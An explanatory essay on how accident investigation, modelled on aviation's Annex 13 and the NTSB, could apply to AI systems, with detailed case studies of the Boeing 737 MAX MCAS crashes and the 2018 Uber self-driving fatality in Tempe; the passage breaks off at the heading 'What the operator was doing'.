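# Accident investigation of AI systems and the transparency it requires

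## What an accident investigation is for and what it needs

An accident investigation examines how and why a harmful event happened, so that similar events can be prevented. Investigators keep it separate from any decision about guilt or damages. The practice is unusually well developed in aviation, which has had international rules for it since 1951. AI systems now need such investigations too, for example when a driverless car kills someone or an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) breaks into a stranger's computers. Most proposals for investigating AI accidents borrow from aviation.

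An accident, in the strict sense, involves unintended physical harm. An incident is any event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, so the term also covers damage that injures no one, such as a leak of private data. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident.

### The purpose and the steps

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets out its rules for accident investigation in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). An investigation's only objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, and investigators may not use it to apportion blame or liability. The rules also cover near misses. ICAO calls the worst of these "serious incidents" and notes that the difference from an accident "lies only in the result".

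A state can still prosecute a pilot or an airline, but only in proceedings separate from the investigation. This separation matters because a mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read his statement will say less, which can leave the next crew flying with the same fault.

The country where an aircraft accident happens normally runs the investigation. It must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and protect the wreckage and any other evidence that could be removed or decay. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the operator to keep the wreckage, the recorders, the maintenance records and its internal memoranda about the event until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases the operator from this duty. The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and it has no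 power to regulate.

Investigators then retrieve data from the recorders, which store the aircraft's sensor readings and what it did, and interview the crew and other witnesses. In a US investigation, a witness may bring one companion, who may be a lawyer, but the companion may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. Investigators test possible explanations by examining components and running simulations. In practice, they return to earlier steps as they learn more. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the example of engine data that leads investigators to make new requests to the manufacturer.

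The investigating state sends the draft report to the states concerned, which have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask. It either works their comments into the text or, if the commenting state prefers, appends them, so readers can see where experts disagreed. ICAO wants the final report published within twelve months if possible or, failing that, an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Safety recommendations can go out at any stage. A state that receives one has ninety days to report what action it is taking, or why it will take none, and the investigating state has to record the response.

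*Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026) reported that states publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13. The figure came from Mark Searle, safety director of the airline association IATA, who said, "I don't think 50% is acceptable". In November 2026 it was still unclear when India would publish its final report on the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people.

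### What gives investigators their reach

Where the model works, it depends first on a legal right to evidence. Annex 13 entitles investigators to all evidence, without restriction or delay, and gives the investigator in charge control over the wreckage and recorders. NTSB investigators can enter property, copy company records and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce, and the agency alone decides how and when anyone tests a part. The NTSB may also publish confidential commercial information, including trade secrets, if that is necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of cause, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice.

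The penalties behind these powers vary widely in severity. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. The civil fine for breaking the Board's aviation rules was at most $1,850 in 2022, though each further day counts as a new violation. That sum is negligible to an aircraft manufacturer, so the subpoena matters far more than the fine. Some governments have also interpreted the international rule on access as allowing restrictions. ICAO amended Annex 13 in March 2026 to rule out that interpretation, effective November 2028.

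Independence from the regulator matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. The NTSB gives this reason for its own separate status, since it often has to examine a transport agency's role in an accident. The president appoints its five members, and only they determine the probable cause. South Korea had no such separation when a Jeju Air jet crashed at Muan airport in December 2024, killing 179 people. According to Asia News Network's *One year after Jeju Air disaster, families still wait for answers*, the investigation board sat under the transport ministry, which also oversees aviation safety and the airport facilities that may have made the crash worse. Families disputed the board's integrity, and the inquiry stalled. Asia News Network's *South Korean President Lee vows all-out investigation* reported that, by the first anniversary, a bill to move the board to the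 prime minister's office was close to passing.

Investigators are hard to keep independent because the people who best understand a machine usually work for its maker. In the United States, the NTSB uses a party system, in which the maker, the operator and others supply technical experts who work under its direction. The agency could hardly manage without them, since it has about 400 staff and handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to its document *The Party System* (its description of the investigative process gives 1,200). Parties may not send lawyers or people who represent claimants or insurers. They must share what they learn, including the findings of any internal review prompted by the accident. They check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose a probable cause, but they take no part in the analysis. The factual reports and the parties' proposals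 go into a public file.

Parties also have to keep quiet about an ongoing investigation. In June 2024, while the NTSB was investigating how a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight that January, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public details and speculated about causes, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information that the investigation was producing, according to Flying's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Sharing Door Plug Blow Out Investigative Details*. The company had also described the inquiry as a search for the individual who did the work on the panel, although a no-blame investigation does not aim to single out an individual.

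The party system lets the firms with the most to lose take part in the investigation but excludes victims' families, so those firms could bias its findings. Supervision, the firms' exclusion from the analysis and the public file reduce that risk but don't remove it, because the agency still depends on the maker to explain its own design. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of NTSB aviation investigations, recommended ways to strengthen the party process.

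Finally, the law limits how others can use the results. No part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. American courts enforce this rule. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible, but the judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. ICAO also protects cockpit voice recordings and witness statements from other uses, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. The public gets the findings and the facts behind them, but witnesses speak candidly to investigators partly because their raw testimony is not made public.

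### Inquiries with other aims

Several inquiries may follow the same event, and they often want the same evidence for different ends.

| Inquiry | The question | How it gets evidence | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What brought this about, and what would prevent the next one? | Statutory access and subpoenas | Facts, causes and recommendations |
| Criminal investigation | Did someone commit an offence that a prosecutor can prove? | Warrants and seizure | Evidence at trial, and often little if no trial follows |
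| Regulator's defect inquiry | Does the product break a rule or need a recall? | Formal demands to the maker | Letters and recall notices, often with redactions |
| Civil lawsuit | Does the defendant owe the claimant damages? | Court-supervised exchange of documents | Court filings, unless a settlement or court order keeps them closed |
| Company postmortem | What broke, and how can the company fix it? | The company's own records | Whatever the company decides to publish |

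Software companies also often run their postmortems on a no-blame principle, and a good postmortem can be technically better than anything an outsider could write. But the company chooses who writes it, what it covers and who reads it. In American aviation, the internal review feeds into the official investigation. Without that link, the internal review is the only account of the accident.

The sharpest conflict is between criminal and safety investigations. The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies unless a crime is suspected, and if the event proves to be a criminal act, the police or the FBI take the lead. In December 2025, South Korean police investigating the Jeju Air crash searched the offices of the accident investigation board and seized its materials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster*. Any such division of responsibility would be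 hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks into computers, because the same event looks like both a malfunction and a crime.

### Two ways of thinking about cause

Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and breaks a wrist. Investigators could describe the accident as a chain of events: a freezer leaked, water spread across the aisle, nobody mopped it up, and the shopper stepped in it. They can check each link, and breaking any one of them would have prevented the fall. The weakness of this method is that the conclusion depends on where investigators choose to start the chain. If they start at the puddle, not the leaking freezer, they will blame a careless cleaner.

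The British psychologist James Reason looked further back, for what he called latent conditions: decisions by designers and managers that do no visible harm until they combine with someone's error on the day. Perhaps the supermarket had cancelled the freezer's service contract and cut the evening cleaning shift months before. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, replaced the chain with a model that treats safety as a problem of control. Legislators, regulators, managers and operators form a safety control structure, in which each level sets limits on the level below and relies on information coming back up. An accident means that this structure failed to enforce a limit, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. In the supermarket, the floor was wet even though everyone followed the rules. Head office set the cleaning budget and saw the wage bill, but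 the staff's notes about leaks stayed in a logbook in the back room.

ICAO's definitions allow both pictures. Causes are the acts, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. ICAO's model format for a final report includes both the immediate and the "deeper systemic" causes. RAND wanted the NTSB to adopt a broader statement of causation.

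The systems view offers no natural place to stop, and the further an investigator moves from the event, the harder it is to show that changing some budget or reporting line would have altered the odds. A manufacturer may also welcome being listed as one factor among many, because its own part then looks smaller. A sound investigation probably has to establish the chain of events in detail first, then use the systems view to decide what to fix. The systems view matters more with software, because code fails by running as built in a situation its builders had not foreseen, rather than by cracking or wearing out.

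### When the failed part is learned software

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so after a failure an engineer can often find the line with the faulty rule. A learned system acquires its behaviour in training, when an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples or rewards. If a self-driving car brakes late for people in dark coats, its maker can print all these numbers but won't find that rule written in them.

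The state can put a guard on physical wreckage, such as a broken turbine blade, but the evidence of an AI failure is mostly data (the model version, the inputs it received and the logs of what it did), usually held on servers that the maker or operator controls. A company can replace an online model overnight for every user, and the version that failed is then lost unless someone kept a copy. Even with a copy, investigators may not be able to reproduce the behaviour, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the websites and programs that an agent interacted with will have changed since.

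Investigators who have the right version of an AI system and the right inputs can run it a thousand times, changing one thing at a time, and count how often the harm recurs. That comes close to directly measuring whether something was a contributing factor in ICAO's sense, which nobody can do with a crashed jet. This only works if someone saved the evidence and the maker lets outsiders use it.

Since 26 November 2026, aviation's Annex 13 has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators can examine evidence from outside the aircraft, including the ground station and the data link. There is less guidance for autonomous machines in general. *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, lists two needs: access to the data a system generated before the accident, and the ability to interpret it. Its entry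 under "practical guidance" is "To be determined".

Meaningful transparency requires both access and interpretation: a stakeholder must be able to obtain, understand and check information well enough to answer their questions about a failure. A stakeholder is anyone with a legitimate need to know why the system failed, including victims, users, regulators, courts and the public. The information they need varies. A bereaved family can learn nothing from a million lines of log but may learn a good deal from a company's one-page summary. A third-party investigator, who neither made nor operated the system, needs more than the summary because they must be able to check it against other evidence. Annex 13 already grades access by stakeholder. Representatives of the countries that built and operated the aircraft see all the relevant evidence, on condition that they don't disclose findings without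 consent. A country whose citizens died receives the facts cleared for release, progress updates and the final report. The public receives the final report but not the cockpit recording.

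## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: reconstructing an automated system from flight recorders

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, an automatic system called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

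MCAS was conventional software, not machine learning, so anyone with Boeing's specification could work out what it would do with a given input. Investigators still found only part of the explanation for the crashes in the flight recorders, and had to get the rest from company documents, simulators and a repair shop in Florida.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its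 predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabiliser, which pilots call trimming, raises or lowers the nose. The software worked in four steps:

1. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane, on each side of the forward fuselage. It also has two flight control computers, but only one of them ran MCAS on any given flight, and that computer used only the vane on its own side.
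2. If the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were in and the vane's reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on their control columns, which also reset MCAS.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the reset, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, starting from wherever the pilots had left the stabiliser.

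When the angle-of-attack reading was correct, MCAS lowered the nose, the angle fell, and MCAS reversed its own trim. But if the vane was stuck at a false high value, MCAS kept repeating the nose-down trim. On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down trim, but on the MAX, Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active. The pilots had to trim all the way back each time or use the cutout switches that remove power from the trim motor.

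### What the recorders showed

A search team recovered the memory of the Lion Air flight data recorder three days after the crash. It held 1,790 parameters from 19 flights. KNKT read out the data at its own facility, with Boeing and investigators from Australia, Singapore and the United States taking part. The cockpit voice recorder stayed on the seabed until January 2019.

From the take-off run to the end of the recording, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. Data from earlier flights in the recorder's memory helped to identify the left sensor as the faulty one, because the gap first appeared on the flight after engineers in Denpasar replaced that sensor on 28 October. On the accident flight, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made his airspeed and altitude displays disagree with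 the first officer's.

The crew retracted the flaps at 23:22:33 UTC. Automatic trim then ran nose-down for about ten seconds, moving the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. A unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The crew extended the flaps again, then retracted them at 23:25:27. From then on, the recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. The captain mostly brought the stabiliser back above 5 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. At 23:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over.

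| Time (UTC) | Trim command | Stabiliser afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic nose-down, 8 s | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:08 | First officer nose-up, 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS nose-down, 3 s, then first officer nose-up, 1 s | 2.9 | 65 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer nose-up, 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 s | 1.3 | 82 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer nose-up, 2 s | 1.3 | |
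| 23:31:43 | MCAS nose-down, 4 s | 0.3 | 93 |
| 23:31:46 | First officer nose-up, 2 s | | |
| 23:31:53 | MCAS nose-down until the recording stops | | |

In that last minute the software trimmed the nose down for more than 20 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for ten. He ended up pulling on the column with more than 100 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for short periods.

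The voice recording shows that the pilots were working on the airspeed problem. The first officer took about a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, on page 10.1, and was still working through its tables when the captain handed over control. Neither pilot identified the moving stabiliser as the fault to deal with. KNKT published timed excerpts from the recording, so outsiders can compare the conversation with the flight data.

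The recorder logs trim commands separately from the stabiliser's position, which revealed unreported crew actions on the aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, when it had the same fault. After several minutes, the recorder logged an automatic nose-down command but the stabiliser did not move, which means a pilot had cut power to the trim motor. Later the stabiliser moved without any electric command, because the crew was turning the trim wheel by hand. The captain had solved the problem with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the aircraft diving, but he left the stick shaker and the cutout switches out of his maintenance entry. KNKT interpreted the rules as making this near miss a serious incident, which the committee should have investigated. The airline's safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after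 the aircraft had crashed.

Investigators also needed to know the aircraft's design to interpret these traces. The 737's speed trim system moves the stabiliser automatically too, but MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, so the flap position helps to tell the two apart. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, so an investigator who had only the manual would have seen unexplained nose-down trim.

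France's investigation bureau, the BEA, analysed the Ethiopian recorders. BEA's *Safety Investigation into Boeing 737 MAX 8 Accident* (2019) announced that the bureau had passed the data to Ethiopia by 18 March 2019, eight days after the crash. The two angle-of-attack vanes agreed during the take-off run, but shortly after take-off the left reached 74.5 degrees while the right read 15.3. The data contain four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabiliser, a sign that a cutout switch had been used, as on the flight from Denpasar.

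### What only documents and tests could explain

The flight recorders could not show how a newly installed sensor came to be 21 degrees out. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired it. In December 2018, investigators and representatives of Boeing and the sensor's maker watched a technician there repeat the work on another sensor. They found that setting one switch on a test instrument to the wrong position could introduce a 25-degree error that the shop's final tests did not catch. The original error could have arisen this way, but the demonstration does not prove that it did. The installation check should have been a second safeguard. Boeing and the NTSB fitted a sensor with a known error to another MAX, and a test in the maintenance manual exposed it. The engineer in Denpasar had not recorded his test values. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for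 redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported that 31 pages were also missing from the aircraft's October maintenance logs.

Boeing relied on a single vane because of its hazard assessment. Engineers rate each possible failure by severity, and the rating limits how often it may happen. A "major" failure may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, and a "hazardous" one up to one in ten million. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so it did not have to carry out the more rigorous analyses that, in KNKT's view, would have identified the single vane as a weak point.

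KNKT also estimated how often the sensor fails. About 250 MAX aircraft, each with two vanes, had flown roughly 2,000 hours each, so one failure meant a rate of one per million sensor-hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. However, an estimate from one failure is weak. KNKT's figures for the whole 737 fleet, 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours, give a rate of about one per ten million hours, right at the limit for a hazardous failure. KNKT's better argument, which does not depend on the rate, is that one faulty sensor should not be enough to cause a potentially hazardous failure.

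Boeing's rating depended on its assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim away the force on the column. This assumption followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Boeing had tested it in a simulator in 2012, but moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false vane reading, so its test pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds to deal with. Boeing staff also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would trim each one out.

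At that time MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and kept the rating. Two uncorrected activations could now move the stabiliser to its nose-down stop. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone had tried the larger movement in a simulator. One chapter mentions a low-speed evaluation that Boeing rated minor, but the analysis finds that no test reached 2.5 degrees.

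Crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The captain of the flight from Denpasar reached for the cutout switches after three minutes and 40 seconds, by which time MCAS had activated twelve times. In December 2018 KNKT, the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and the Indonesian regulator recreated the flights in Boeing's engineering simulator. The investigators could repeat the failure as often as they wanted, but only on Boeing's equipment. They found that short bursts of nose-up trim, like those the Lion Air first officer used, were not enough to hold altitude. After two uncorrected activations, one participant called the control column "too heavy".

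In September 2019, before the final accident reports came out, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* made seven recommendations to the FAA, mainly about how designers should account for several alerts going off at once. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that Boeing and the FAA had certified the MAX on assumptions that did not match how these crews responded to simultaneous alerts. The recommendations included better methods for validating such assumptions and similar reassessments of most other passenger planes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

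It is harder to establish what Boeing told the regulator, because different parts of the FAA knew different things. KNKT found that Boeing had briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the larger movement and updated one description of the system, but had not updated the stabiliser safety assessment. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore never have learned of the change. Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasoning in the minutes. Documents can have gaps, as recorders do, and here they lacked the reasoning behind a decision that investigators most needed to understand.

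The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators that examined the approval process. Reuters reported the panel's finding that MCAS had not been evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. According to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*, the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The panel was critical even though the FAA had commissioned the review, perhaps because the foreign members had relied on the FAA's judgement when they let the MAX fly in their own countries.

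Congress examined internal records in more depth. The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. The committee, unlike safety investigators, was free to assign blame.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

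KNKT appended Lion Air's comments to its report, along with an NTSB specialist's long study of the certification. The Ethiopian investigation handled disagreement very differently.

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) almost four years after the crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the bureau found that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, due to a false vane reading. The bureau left out the NTSB's comments on the draft, so the NTSB posted them on its own website on 27 December 2022, which it called an "unusual step" (NTSB, 2022). The BEA joined the NTSB's criticism a week later, according to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).

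All three agencies agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but they disagreed about what else had contributed. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* summarised the American position that the crew's response, its handling of engine thrust and the airline's training also mattered, and that MCAS alone had not made the aircraft unrecoverable. The Ethiopian bureau pointed to an electrical problem as the cause of the vane's failure. The NTSB found no evidence for this in the report and thought that a bird had probably struck the vane. In a second set of comments (NTSB, 2023), the NTSB added that the bureau had put new material into the report without letting the NTSB review the changes.

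Both sides had a stake in the findings. The Ethiopian bureau belonged to the transport ministry, and the state owned the airline. The NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft, and a focus on the pilots draws some attention away from Boeing. The BEA's support for the NTSB therefore deserves considerable weight, since the BEA had analysed the recorders itself and France is home to Boeing's main competitor, Airbus. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that both agencies said the Ethiopian bureau had ignored or suppressed information from the two recorders.

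The right under Annex 13 to have comments appended to the report failed in this case. A reader of the Ethiopian report alone would not learn that the experts who had read out the recorders disagreed with it. The disagreement became public because two well-resourced agencies already had the data and could publish without the bureau's consent. A victim's family, or a small country with citizens on board, could not have done the same.

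### Between the two crashes

The Lion Air data quickly showed the mechanism. According to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash. The directive required the MAX flight manual to include the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command, for use under certain conditions. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin with the same advice. KNKT published its preliminary report that month, and the simulator sessions followed in December.

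Within six weeks, the investigators, Boeing and the FAA all knew that one false reading could set off repeated nose-down trim, and that crews found it hard to handle. But the MAX kept flying with the same software. The interim remedy assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly, the same assumption that had just failed. KNKT later explained that the fault was hard to recognise because a typical runaway moves the stabiliser continuously, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again five seconds later.

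In December 2018, FAA analysts calculated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a hearing of the House committee, long after the second crash.

The MAX was supposed to alert pilots whenever the two vanes disagreed, but a software error had tied the alert to an optional display that only about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and scheduled the correction for 2020. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing brought the correction forward, but a company review board again concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue. KNKT disagreed because it thought the alert would probably have led the crew from Denpasar to report the fault, and the engineer in Jakarta to test the vane.

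The Ethiopian pilots had the new instructions. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary findings, they carried out the runaway procedure and switched off the trim motor, but then could not trim by hand. The manual trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed rises, so the NTSB thought the pilots' handling of thrust mattered. Electric trim was working again shortly before the crash, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more. Better handling might have saved the aircraft, but the procedure left the pilots very little room for error.

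Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide only after this second crash, for about 20 months. Boeing then changed MCAS so that it acts only if both vanes agree, acts once per false reading, and never trims further than pilots can counter with the column. These changes address the single faulty vane, the repeated commands and the column forces that pilots could not overcome, all of which were already in the Lion Air data that investigators recovered in November 2018.

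## The Uber test car in Tempe: reconstructing a perception failure

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash.

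Unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, Uber's software had to classify each object on the road, and then applied its engineers' rules to that classification. The NTSB reconstructed both the classifications and the rules, and the rules explain much of the failure. It is still unclear why the software misclassified Herzberg.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their data and classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted each object's path and used the predictions to plan the car's movements. This table condenses the NTSB's timeline.

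| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detected her and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Treated her as new again |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Kept the class and used her tracking history |
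| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane | Dropped her history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Treated her as new |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept the class and used her history |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
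| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turned the wheel, which disengaged the software |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car began to slow for a right turn on its route, at the next junction, before the software recognised an emergency. An investigator with only a speed trace might have wrongly concluded that the car had reacted to Herzberg.

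### Why the software could not predict her path

To predict a path, the software combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on its class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Pedestrians had no set goal either unless near a crosswalk. The software could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

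Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. Herzberg was walking from left to right across the road, and a few successive positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. But after each change of class, the software treated her as a new object with no known movement. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

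Uber's software had no rule for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, even though Uber knew that they did and its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained its operators to look out for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

The NTSB writes that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. This conflicts with the agency's own description of the system, which could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk but assigned that person no goal. The missing goal explains why the system predicted her path wrongly, but not why it misclassified her. Developers usually train object classifiers on labelled examples, so the error may have come from the training data, which perhaps contained few people pushing bicycles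 at night. The report does not analyse the training data or the classifier, and mentions machine learning only in general terms.

### The second without braking

The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The software did not alert the operator when this second began.

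The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when that second began. It slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the second. At the average of about 42 mph, it covered 61 feet (19 metres), so about 12 feet remained.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

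Removing the pause alone would have changed little, because the software could not have prevented the collision within its braking limits and so would still have slowed the car only gently. If Uber had also let it brake up to those limits to soften a crash, a rough calculation from the reported speeds suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The jerk limit meant that the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Tempe police found that the car was physically able to brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. It had 73 feet, which left almost no time for the brakes to respond. But delaying the car's arrival even slightly might have saved her. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only 2.1 feet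 further to be clear of the car, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function to work only up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car in Tempe. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that was not a party to the investigation, is better evidence. A standard XC90, driven at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, either avoided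 it or slowed considerably.

### How investigators got the data

Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the investigation under the NTSB's party system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a working paper in the public file, an NTSB investigator led the group that studied the software. The other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo.

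Uber gave the investigators data on the preparations for the trip and the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. It also summarised when the software had detected Herzberg and how it had classified her. The investigators also asked for a playback of the sensor data and built their timeline from it. This required the developer's cooperation, which the NTSB has not always had in its Tesla investigations.

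The NTSB could check part of Uber's data independently. Volvo's control modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their record of the car's movement agreed with Uber's. But the Volvo systems that might have detected Herzberg were off and had recorded nothing, so the most important part of the timeline, how Uber's software classified her and predicted her path, came from Uber alone. Nothing suggests that Uber altered these records, which reflect badly on the company, but an investigator dealing with a less candid company would have had no second record to check them against.

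Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The newer software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer suppressed braking. It also included other changes, so the replay doesn't show which change would have saved Herzberg. Investigators could have learned that by rerunning the original software with one rule changed at a time, but the NTSB describes no such test.

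Macrae counted 43 documents in the NTSB's public file, besides the final report. Uber also published its internal safety review and an external one by a team led by a former head of the NTSB. Several researchers have used this material to question the NTSB's reasoning, but outsiders can't repeat the replay because that would require Uber's software and the full sensor data.

### What the operator was doing

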